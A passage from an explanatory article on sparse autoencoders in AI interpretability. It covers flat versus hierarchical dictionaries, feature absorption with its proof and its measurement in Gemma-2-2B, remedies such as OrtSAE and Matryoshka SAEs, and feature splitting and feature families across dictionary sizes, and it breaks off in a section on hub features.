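# Hierarchical and flat features in sparse autoencoders, and what they mean for explaining large models

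## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what would make them flat or hierarchical?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. People can often name a feature, such as legal terms or words that begin with "w". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use these lists as inventories of what a language or vision model represents. The standard training method does not organize the list, and a hundred thousand unsorted features are hard to read through. People tend to group specific things under general ones, such as elephants under animals and animals under living things. A growing body of research therefore examines whether the features, or whatever in the model they reflect, form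 a hierarchy from general to specific, and whether such a hierarchy would make large models easier to explain.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network of this kind processes its input in layers. The state of the computation after each layer is a vector of numbers, called the activation vector. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the vector has 512 entries. An entry, or neuron, is easiest to interpret when it stands for one property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in vision models do this, but that it seems rare in large language models, where neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

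The alternative is to look for directions. A *concept* is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any method has found it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, every concept has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

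Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the activation vector, $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is the concept's strength on that input, which is zero for most concepts most of the time. Whether a picture contains an elephant, for example, is a complicated, non-linear function of the pixels. The hypothesis is only that the activations represent the answer linearly.

Earlier work tended to use this name for two different claims, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separated in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. *Linear representation* is the equation above, while *linear accessibility* means that one can recover each feature's strength from the activation vector with a single dot product. Linear representation does not imply linear accessibility, which needs more dimensions to store the same number of features.

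A vector with 512 entries has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model needs many more concepts than that. In *superposition*, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks that had to compress five synthetic concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network kept only the two most important. It kept more when they were rare, but the concepts then interfered with each other, so when one was present, others seemed faintly present too. This interference does little harm among concepts that seldom occur together.

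Garg and colleagues bound the number of dimensions needed to represent $m$ concepts when at most $k$ are present at once. A non-linear decoder can recover the concepts from a number of dimensions that grows as $k \log(m/k)$, whereas a linear decoder needs roughly $k^2 \log m$. In both cases, the number of concepts can be exponential in the number of dimensions, provided that few are present together. These bounds show that superposition is possible on a large scale, but not how much of it a given model uses.

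### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of vectors. Signal-processing researchers have long studied this problem as sparse coding or dictionary learning, and they call the learned directions atoms. An SAE is a neural-network version of the same thing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one of the simplest designs. The encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix $M$, adds a bias $b$ and sets negative results to zero, which leaves one non-negative number $c_i$ for each item in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each $c_i$ by a direction $f_i$ and adds up the results:

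$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The squared error on the left measures how far the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ falls from the original. The penalty on the right is the sum of the $c_i$, times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most of the $c_i$ to zero. Cunningham and colleagues let the rows of $M$ also serve as the directions $f_i$ and held each row at unit length. Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty without setting any more of the $c_i$ to zero, by shrinking them and lengthening the directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more general form in which the encoder and decoder have separate weights.

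A *feature* is one element of the learned dictionary, with an activation $c_i$ on each input and a direction $f_i$ in activation space. The *dictionary size* is the number of features. Cunningham and colleagues set it as a multiple of the length of the activation vector, so a factor of two on Pythia-70M gives 1,024 features. *L0* is the average number of features that are active ($c_i > 0$) on an input. The penalty in the loss stands in for L0, which gradient-based training cannot reduce directly because a count changes in jumps.

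SAEs differ in the rule that decides which features are active. ReLU, the rule above, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features without a penalty. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

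Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that if the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly and the inputs cover every combination of concepts, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces the activations. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features on some inputs. But a trained SAE may never reach that solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic vectors built from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the whole dictionary, and in the best configuration an average of only 3.6% of the true directions had a close match. The test was hard because about eight directions were active at a time, and it used the plain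 ReLU design, so the figure is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Still, the result shows that good reconstruction does not prove that the features are the model's own concepts.

### What "flat" means

Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five features of one dictionary, with descriptions by GPT-4: parts of personal names, actions performed by a subject or object, the letter W, the number 5, and legal terms. Neighbours on the list are unrelated, and the researchers called the order arbitrary. Order doesn't affect the loss, because the reconstruction and the penalty are both sums, and neither changes when the features are shuffled together with their weights. The same is true with TopK, which ranks features by their activation and ignores their position. In Peng and colleagues' theorem, too, the dictionary is unique only up to a renumbering of its features.

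Features affect one another during training because their directions overlap in the reconstruction. But the loss has no term that marks one feature as general and another as specific, and the trained SAE stores no links between them. A *flat dictionary* is a set of features trained and read as an unordered list.

Suppose that 20% of inputs contain an animal, and a quarter of those, or 5% of all inputs, contain an elephant. Every input with an elephant also has an animal in it, since elephants are animals. A flat SAE could learn one feature for *animal* and one for *elephant*, with one at position 40 of the dictionary and the other at position 9,000. These positions don't show that the concepts are related, so a researcher would have to find the connection by counting how often the two features are active together or by comparing their directions. An SAE's dictionary can therefore be flat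 even if the model's concepts are hierarchical.

Even this small example causes problems for the method. No input contains an elephant without containing an animal, which violates the condition in Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem that inputs cover every combination of features. (They prove a separate recovery result for data in which a parent feature is active whenever its child is.) The sparsity penalty also applies to both features on every elephant input, which favours solutions where the general feature is inactive on elephants, a fault researchers call feature absorption.

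### Four meanings of "hierarchy"

The most familiar kind of hierarchy is implication between concepts. For example, if something is an elephant, it is an animal. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, define a *parent* as the more general property of an input and a *child* as a more specific property within its scope, so that the child's presence typically implies the parent's. They include strict cases, such as tennis and sport, and looser ones, such as a tennis racket and tennis. The word "typically" allows for the looser cases, since a person can be sure of seeing a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash. For features, the corresponding measure is *activation coverage*, the share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active. A faithful pair of features for *animal* and *elephant*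 would have a coverage of 100%. With the roles swapped, coverage would be 25% if elephants appeared in a quarter of the animal inputs. This asymmetry distinguishes a parent and child from two concepts that merely tend to occur together.

A hierarchy can be a tree or a more general *directed acyclic graph*. In a tree, one item sits at the top and every other item has exactly one parent. A directed acyclic graph requires only that links run from parent to child and that no chain of links leads back to its start, so an item may have several parents. For example, *elephant calf* falls under both *elephant* and *young animal*, and each of those falls under *animal*. A tree could keep only one of *elephant calf*'s two parents. Grandien and colleagues use a directed acyclic graph and leave out direct links between items that a longer path already joins, so *animal* has no direct link to *elephant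 calf*.

"Hierarchy" can also describe how directions sit relative to one another, with no reference to which inputs contain what. Costa and colleagues, paraphrasing earlier work on language models by Park and colleagues, call a dictionary *conditionally orthogonal* if directions at different levels of the hierarchy are perpendicular:

$$D_i^\top D_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

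where $D_i$ is the direction of item $i$ and $\ell(i)$ its level. Directions at the same level may overlap. The directions for *elephant* and *giraffe* could thus have a good deal in common, while both stand at right angles to the one for *animal*. That arrangement makes sense if the elephant direction carries only what an elephant adds to being an animal.

Right angles alone are weak evidence of a hierarchy, because unrelated concepts in superposition are also nearly perpendicular. Overlapping directions do not prove that two concepts are related, either. Garg and colleagues constructed arrangements in which different concepts have highly correlated directions but a linear readout can still separate them. Linear readout requires the direction of one concept to be nearly perpendicular to the vector that reads off another.

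People also speak of a hierarchy between whole dictionaries. Peng and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on the same activations. Where a small dictionary has one feature for animals, a large one may have separate features for elephants, dogs and birds, a change known as feature splitting. The coarse feature is not necessarily the parent of the fine ones, because the SAEs are trained separately and nothing in the training requires the coarse feature to be active wherever a fine one is.

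Finally, the later layers of a model build on the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues took a layer-5 feature that responds inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis, and searched earlier layers for the features that cause it to activate. This relation is causal, and the earlier feature need not be more general than the later one. Explaining how a model computes an answer requires tracing such connections. The dispute over whether SAE features are hierarchical, however, is mostly about implication, directions and dictionary size.

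### A precedent in sparse coding

Researchers were building trees into dictionaries well before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, noted that ordinary sparse coding treats each atom independently of the rest, and they arranged the atoms in a tree. Their rule was that the decomposition of a signal may use an atom only if it also uses all of that atom's ancestors:

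$$c_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c_k \neq 0 \ \text{ for every ancestor } k \text{ of } j$$

They enforced it through the penalty. For each atom they formed a group containing the atom and all its descendants, and they replaced the usual sum of coefficients with a weighted sum of the lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors, $\sum_g w_g \lVert c_g \rVert$. This penalty tends to set whole groups to zero at once, so a parent drops out together with everything beneath it.

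The animal example shows the effect. With *animal* as the parent of *elephant*, the groups are {animal, elephant} and {elephant}, and with equal weights the penalty is

$$\sqrt{c_{\text{animal}}^2 + c_{\text{elephant}}^2} + |c_{\text{elephant}}|$$

On an elephant input, $c_{\text{elephant}}$ is already well above zero, so a small $c_{\text{animal}}$ hardly changes the square root, and the parent feature can activate with almost no added penalty. The ordinary penalty, $|c_{\text{animal}}| + |c_{\text{elephant}}|$, increases by the full size of $c_{\text{animal}}$, even when it is small.

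In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), a longer version of the work, Jenatton and colleagues used tree-structured and flat dictionaries to fill in missing pixels in small patches of photographs. The tree had lower error at every proportion of missing pixels they tested, narrowly at 50% (a scaled error of 18.6 against 19.3) and more clearly at 90% (65.9 against 72.1). They also learned a tree of 13 topics from 1,714 machine-learning conference papers, with common function words at the root and subfields such as neuroscience further down. When they used learned topics to classify newsgroup posts, the tree and the flat dictionary performed about equally, but they claimed the tree was easier to interpret.

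The method is difficult to apply to SAEs. The image-patch trees in that comparison had at most 401 atoms, and the researchers had to choose the trees' shape beforehand. A follow-up, *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011), relaxed this requirement by starting from a larger tree and pruning the irrelevant parts. Jenatton and colleagues also warned that their rule can fail when coefficients cannot be negative, because that constraint sets more of them to zero. ReLU imposes the same constraint on SAE features.

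More recent experiments apply the rule to the data instead of the learner. In Plascencia's synthetic vectors, some of the known directions were paired so that the child never occurred without its parent, and the SAE had no built-in tree. Raising the share of paired directions from none to half made no measurable difference to how well the learned features matched the true ones, and pairing all of them made the match only slightly worse. The SAEs did badly even with no pairs, so the hierarchy cannot have been the main cause of their failure there.

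## Why does training for sparsity damage general features?

A general feature is redundant whenever a more specific one is active. On an elephant input, an SAE can use the elephant feature to represent both "elephant" and "animal", and leave the animal feature at zero. This reconstructs the input just as well with one fewer active feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this behavior feature absorption. They proved that it lowers the training loss in a simple case, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

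### The saving in the animal example

Let $a$ and $e$ be perpendicular directions of length one for *animal* and *elephant*, and let each concept have strength 1 when it is present. With the frequencies used earlier, 15% of inputs contain an animal that is not an elephant and have the activation vector $a$. Another 5% contain an elephant and have the vector $a + e$. An SAE with one feature for each concept has one active feature on the first group and two on the second, so the expected L0 for the pair is

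$$0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.25$$

Now suppose the elephant feature's direction is $a + e$ instead of $e$, and the animal feature doesn't fire on elephants. The elephant feature alone reconstructs $a + e$ exactly, and the animal feature still reconstructs every other animal. Expected L0 falls to $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20$. But the animal feature now fires on only 15 of every 20 animals, or 75%, and its activation coverage of the elephant feature has dropped from 100% to zero.

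Comparing decoder directions would not reveal the problem, because the animal feature's direction is still $a$. The fault is in the encoder, which has to read $a - e$ instead of $a$ to output 1 on $a$ alone and 0 on an elephant. This requires the encoder and decoder to have different weights, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that tying them, as Cunningham and colleagues did, can prevent absorption.

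### The proof

Chanin and colleagues wrote down a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption, at $\delta = 0$, to full absorption, at $\delta = 1$. For the animal example, it looks like this:

| | Encoder reads | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Animal feature | $a - \delta e$ | $a$ |
| Elephant feature | $e$ | $e + \delta a$ |

On an animal that is not an elephant, the two activations are 1 and 0, whatever the value of $\delta$. On an elephant they are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

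$$(1-\delta)\,a + (e + \delta a) = a + e$$

Reconstruction is therefore perfect across the whole family, and only the sparsity penalty changes. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent without the child and $p_{11}$ the probability of both together, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

The slope in $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$, so the loss falls as absorption increases, provided the child sometimes occurs. In the animal example, the sum is $0.25 - 0.05\,\delta$. L0 would stay at 0.25 until $\delta$ reached 1, but the penalty used in its place falls steadily as $\delta$ increases.

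The proof assumes that the concepts are perpendicular and always equally strong, that the child never occurs without the parent, that the SAE has no biases, and that no other feature interferes. It also compares SAEs only within this one family, so it shows that moving from the faithful solution toward absorption lowers the loss, but not that training must end in absorption.

Only part of the saving comes from the elephant direction growing to length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If every direction must have length one, the elephant activation rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead, and the total activation on an elephant input is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This total still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The incentive is therefore smaller but remains, and the expected penalty in the example ends at 0.22 instead of 0.20.

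### What training finds in small synthetic cases

To test whether training does this, Chanin and colleagues built vectors from four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four features. The first concept was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered every one. The researchers then made the second concept occur only with the first, still 5% of the time overall. The first feature stopped activating whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became the sum of the two concepts' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two concepts perfectly.

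Absorption is all-or-nothing only when the concepts' strengths are constant. When the parent's strength varied, the absorbing feature could no longer supply the right amount of the parent concept, so the parent feature activated weakly to make up the difference. Its activation was 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength and zero when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. It also appeared when they loosened the hierarchy so that the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent feature's activation was then 0.67 when the child was present and 1.00 otherwise.

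Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features does not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues repeated the test with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. Absorption was just as clear. Under a fixed limit, each feature that absorption switches off allows another to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

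Sparsity can also erase the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, confusingly use "absorption" for this reverse case, in which concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared fruit direction. With $k$ children active at once, a residual scale $\alpha$ and a charge of $\lambda$ per active feature, they find that the shared direction is cheaper once

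$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The switch happens when the total penalty for $k$ features, at $\lambda$ each, exceeds the penalty for one feature plus an error of $\alpha^2$ per child. In synthetic tests, the formula predicted the switch to within 15%. The rest of this account uses the first meaning, in which a specific feature takes over some of the general feature's cases.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

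Testing for absorption in a real model requires a general concept whose true cases are known. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling, because every token made of English letters has a first letter, and every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then ran the activation vector at the new word through SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public set from Google DeepMind. The SAEs they used have about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

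Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe for each letter as the ground truth. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, and here each probe learned one direction in activation space that separates words starting with its letter from the rest. They trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and ran the tests on the other 20%. For each letter, they also found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

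No SAE feature matched the probes on average. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter features that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while those with a high L0 tended to have features that missed fewer words but were wrong more often. In a layer-3 SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looked like a good "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. Yet feature 6510 did not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead.

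Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main feature's typical activation, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

That overlap could have been a coincidence that didn't affect the model's behavior. To check, the researchers set individual features to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Removing feature 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. When they took the S direction out of feature 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the model was using the S component of the "short" feature to spell the word. This is the most convincing evidence in the study, although it concerns a single word.

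For the wider survey, they counted an absorption when none of the letter's main features activated on a word that the probe classified correctly. The feature with the largest causal effect also had to have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect had to exceed the second-largest by at least 1. The *absorption rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They allowed a letter to have several main features, since an SAE may reasonably have separate ones for capital and lower-case L.

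The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in SAEs that the researchers trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The count is conservative because it excludes partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several features. It also stops at layer 17, because by about layer 18 Gemma has copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer, and changing the original word's activations no longer has an effect.

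### The SAEBench absorption score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, removed that limit by dropping the causal step. Their score asks how much of the letter direction each feature supplies. They train a probe for each letter and write its direction, at unit length, as $p$. The main features are the one that best predicts the letter, plus any further feature that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. On each test word, the contributions of the main features and of the other features are

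$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} c_i\, f_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{others}} c_i\, f_i \cdot p$$

where the second sum includes only features with a positive contribution. If $M$ falls short of $x \cdot p$, the amount actually present in the activation vector, the word scores $A/(A+M)$. Otherwise it scores zero. The result is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. (Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this number, so that higher is better.)

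In the animal example, with $a$ as the probe direction, an elephant has $M = 1 - \delta$ and $A = \delta$, so it scores $\delta$, while other animals score zero. Elephants are a quarter of the animals, so the average score is $\delta/4$, or 0.25 under full absorption. At $\delta = 0.5$ the new score is 0.125, while the original count would be zero because the animal feature is still active.

The drawback of this sensitivity is that the default settings require no minimum similarity to the probe, so small accidental overlaps also count. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a stricter "full absorption" figure beside the average, which counts only cases where the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the letter direction. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

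The SAEBench score also showed absorption getting worse as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, and easing at higher L0. Of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared, only the Matryoshka SAE, which trains coarse features to work without the fine ones, kept absorption nearly constant as the dictionary grew. Enlarging the dictionary therefore doesn't fix absorption, and raising L0 produces features that activate on too many inputs.

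It is less clear how noisy the absorption score is. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the SAEBench measures and found two unfit for use, but left absorption out because it diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring general quality.

### A label with hidden exceptions

People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs where it is most active. For feature 6510, those inputs are all words that start with S. The list can't show exceptions such as "short", because the feature is not active on them. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and an unknown number of other words". Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that responds to 95% of the S words and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

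Automated checks of labels can miss this too. In a common method, a language model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on each input in a sample, half of which are active inputs and half random inactive ones. Suppose the absorbed animal feature is labeled "animal". Only about 3 of 50 random inactive inputs would contain an elephant, so the model would predict 97 of 100 cases correctly, even though the feature fails to activate on a quarter of all animals. If the only exception were a single rare word, the sample would almost never include it.

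The missing cases matter most when someone relies on a feature as a detector. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as examples of what a feature should track completely. They also tried to change the letter the model predicted by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. In the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the prediction changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce that pattern, though they did not trace the failures to it.

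### Pushing directions apart

In the animal example, the absorbed elephant direction $a + e$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $a$, while the faithful direction $e$ has none. That suggests a remedy that needs no hierarchy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on features that point in similar directions. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 features would be too slow, so at every training step they shuffle the features into $K = 8$ chunks and look for each feature's closest neighbour within its own chunk:

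$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{i \in C_k} \Big( \max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i} \cos(f_i, f_j) \Big)^2$$

Here $C_k$ is the $k$-th chunk. A pair split between chunks in one step is likely to share a chunk in a later one. The rest of the design is the same as in BatchTopK, and the dictionary is still flat.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE's absorption score was 65% lower than BatchTopK's, a drop of 0.17. The reductions were smaller in layer 20 of the same model (57%) and in layer 20 of Llama-3-8B (53%), where Korznikov and colleagues gave the full figures:

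| | Gemma-2-2B: absorption | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | Llama-3-8B: absorption | Llama-3-8B: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

OrtSAE's explained variance is less than one percentage point below BatchTopK's, and it takes 4% to 11% longer to train. Matryoshka SAEs have far less absorption but reconstruct activations less accurately. Korznikov and colleagues also fault them for feature hedging, which happens when a dictionary is too small to separate correlated concepts and mixes them instead.

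In one example of what the penalty changes, a BatchTopK feature that is active only on the word "Queen" turned out to be close to a sum of two OrtSAE features, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The specific feature had included the general direction, as the theory predicts. Such examples were chosen for how well they decompose, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

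Part of OrtSAE's improvement on the SAEBench score may come from fewer accidental overlaps rather than fewer exceptions, because the score counts any positive overlap with the probe and OrtSAE reduces overlap everywhere. Korznikov and colleagues also report a 6% gain on the spurious correlation removal test, one of the two measures that Chanin later found unfit for evaluating SAEs.

The penalty also applies to both good and bad overlaps. The directions for *elephant* and *giraffe* might be similar because the model represents them as similar, but OrtSAE still pushes them apart.

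### What absorption implies about the model

Absorption can occur even if the model itself doesn't represent elephants as a kind of animal. It occurred in the synthetic experiments, where the concept directions were perpendicular and came from no model, and the only hierarchy was in which concepts occurred together. Absorption alone therefore doesn't show that a model organizes its concepts hierarchically. For it to occur in a real model, the model must represent both concepts, and one must nearly always accompany the other in the data. For example, the word "short" starts with S in every text, however Gemma organizes its knowledge of words. The co-occurrence need not be perfect, since partial absorption appeared at 95%.

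A general feature that fails to activate on some words it should cover is equally poor evidence that the model lacks the general concept. The S feature did not activate on "short", even though the probe found the S direction there and the model used it to spell the word.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might even help to recover a hierarchy, because it leaves a mismatch between encoder and decoder, in which the parent's encoder subtracts the child and the child's decoder adds the parent. They caution that other things could cause the same mismatch. The more obvious method, counting how often two features are active together, fails under full absorption. The animal and elephant features would never be active on the same input, so they would look like alternatives, such as cat and dog.

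## What does it show when one feature splits into several in a larger dictionary?

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is another way to look for general and specific features. A small dictionary has to cover the same activations with fewer features, so its features tend to be broad. In feature splitting, narrower features replace these broad ones in a larger dictionary. Having more features available, combined with a penalty on active ones, can produce what look like levels of a hierarchy even from concepts that have none.

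### From one base64 feature to many

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described splitting in a very small one-layer language model. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the layer's 512 neurons, and compared the dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features in detail.

The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This feature seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three base64 features, which together were active on about the same tokens. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The researchers could not interpret the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Its top examples contained stretches of encoded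 plain text, while those of the other two features did not. The 16,384-feature dictionary had many more base64 features.

At least one of these distinctions affects the model's predictions, though nobody had looked for it. When the digit feature is active, the model is less likely to predict another digit. The tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token indicates that something else comes next.

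The three features do not form a neat taxonomy, though. Encoded plain text also consists largely of letters and digits, so the third feature overlaps with the other two. The 4,096-feature dictionary also has no general base64 feature to serve as their parent, so a researcher who wants one has to take it from the smaller dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues traced features from one dictionary to the next by comparing activations. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair of features' activations twice, once on only the tokens where the first feature was active and once on only those where the second was, and kept the higher value. In the animal example, with constant activations, the ordinary cosine similarity between *animal* and *elephant* is 0.5, but on elephant inputs alone it is 1. The measure therefore detects a narrow feature inside a broad one, however rare the narrow one is.

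They drew a link wherever the value exceeded about 0.4, which kept the graph small enough to read. That is a low threshold for linking a parent and child. If activations are constant, the value on the child's inputs is the square root of the activation coverage, so 0.4 corresponds to only 16% coverage.

The smallest dictionary had three features for technical writing, while the larger ones had separate features for "the" and "a" and for different fields. The finer features also had more specific effects on the model's output. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose raised the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The machine-learning version raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and the abstract algebra version raised those of "quotient" and "subgroup". But Bricken and colleagues found the structure "more complex than a tree", because features merged as well as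 split from one dictionary size to the next.

*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes each cluster with one broader feature. This would explain why small dictionaries have features that are active on every word beginning with the token "P", which seemed a strange use of the model's neurons. A larger dictionary had many "P" features for different contexts, with different effects on the output.

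This conjecture doesn't require a hierarchy in the model, because the narrow features would be the real ones and the broad feature a by-product of the small dictionary. A hierarchy of concepts would require the model to represent both.

Splitting also occurs in larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Their larger dictionaries also contained features for concepts that the smaller ones had missed, so not all of the new features came from splitting.

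### Feature families

A hierarchy might also appear within a single dictionary, as broad features that are active together with narrower ones. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such groups, which they call feature families. They trained separate TopK SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole abstract.

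The procedure starts from features whose labels predict their activations well. Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of abstracts on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $f_i$ the number on which $i$ is active. Two features can be linked only if

$$\frac{C_{ij}}{f_i} > 0.1$$

The algorithm builds a maximum spanning tree from these links, which joins the features without loops while keeping the strongest links. It then points each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one, and a family is everything reachable from a feature with no parent. To find smaller families, the researchers remove the parents and repeat the process, three times in all. They also discard near-duplicates.

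One family might have a feature for machine learning in astronomy at the top and features for neural networks or Gaussian processes below it. A typical family had five to seven members. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family and tried to predict from it which abstracts would activate the family's features. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the share of features in families that passed this test fell from 36% to 24% in astrophysics and rose from 23% to 41% in machine learning.

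The tree shape and the direction of the links come from the algorithm rather than the data, because a spanning tree never has loops and the algorithm always makes the more frequent feature the parent. But the data could have contradicted the claim that children occur with their parent but rarely with one another. In astrophysics, parent and child were active together 7 to 12 times as often as two children were. In machine learning, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5, and the lowest value came from the largest dictionary. Even a ratio well above 1 partly reflects frequency, because a common feature will be active alongside most other features more often than a rare one.

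O'Neill and colleagues also compared their dictionaries with one another, matching features by decoder direction. Some matches looked like textbook splitting. For example, a feature for periodicity appeared at all three dictionary sizes, and the largest dictionary added one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of active galaxy. Other matches were accidental, such as when the feature for luminous blue variables (LBV), a class of star, was the nearest match for features about Lyman break galaxies (LBG) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models, which have little in common with it beyond similar abbreviations.

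They then traced features from the smallest dictionary to the largest, both directly and through the middle one. If features split cleanly, both routes should lead to the same features. The routes matched for some features, mostly in sets of three or fewer, but the overlap for the rest was generally between zero and 0.6. The number of active features also rose, from 16 to 32 to 64, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size.

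### Hubs that are not parents

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of features that are active on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. After removing the links between pairs with low scores, they were left with many isolated features and some small clusters. Several clusters had a hub-and-spoke shape, with one feature linked to all the others. This hub may look like the parent of the other features.

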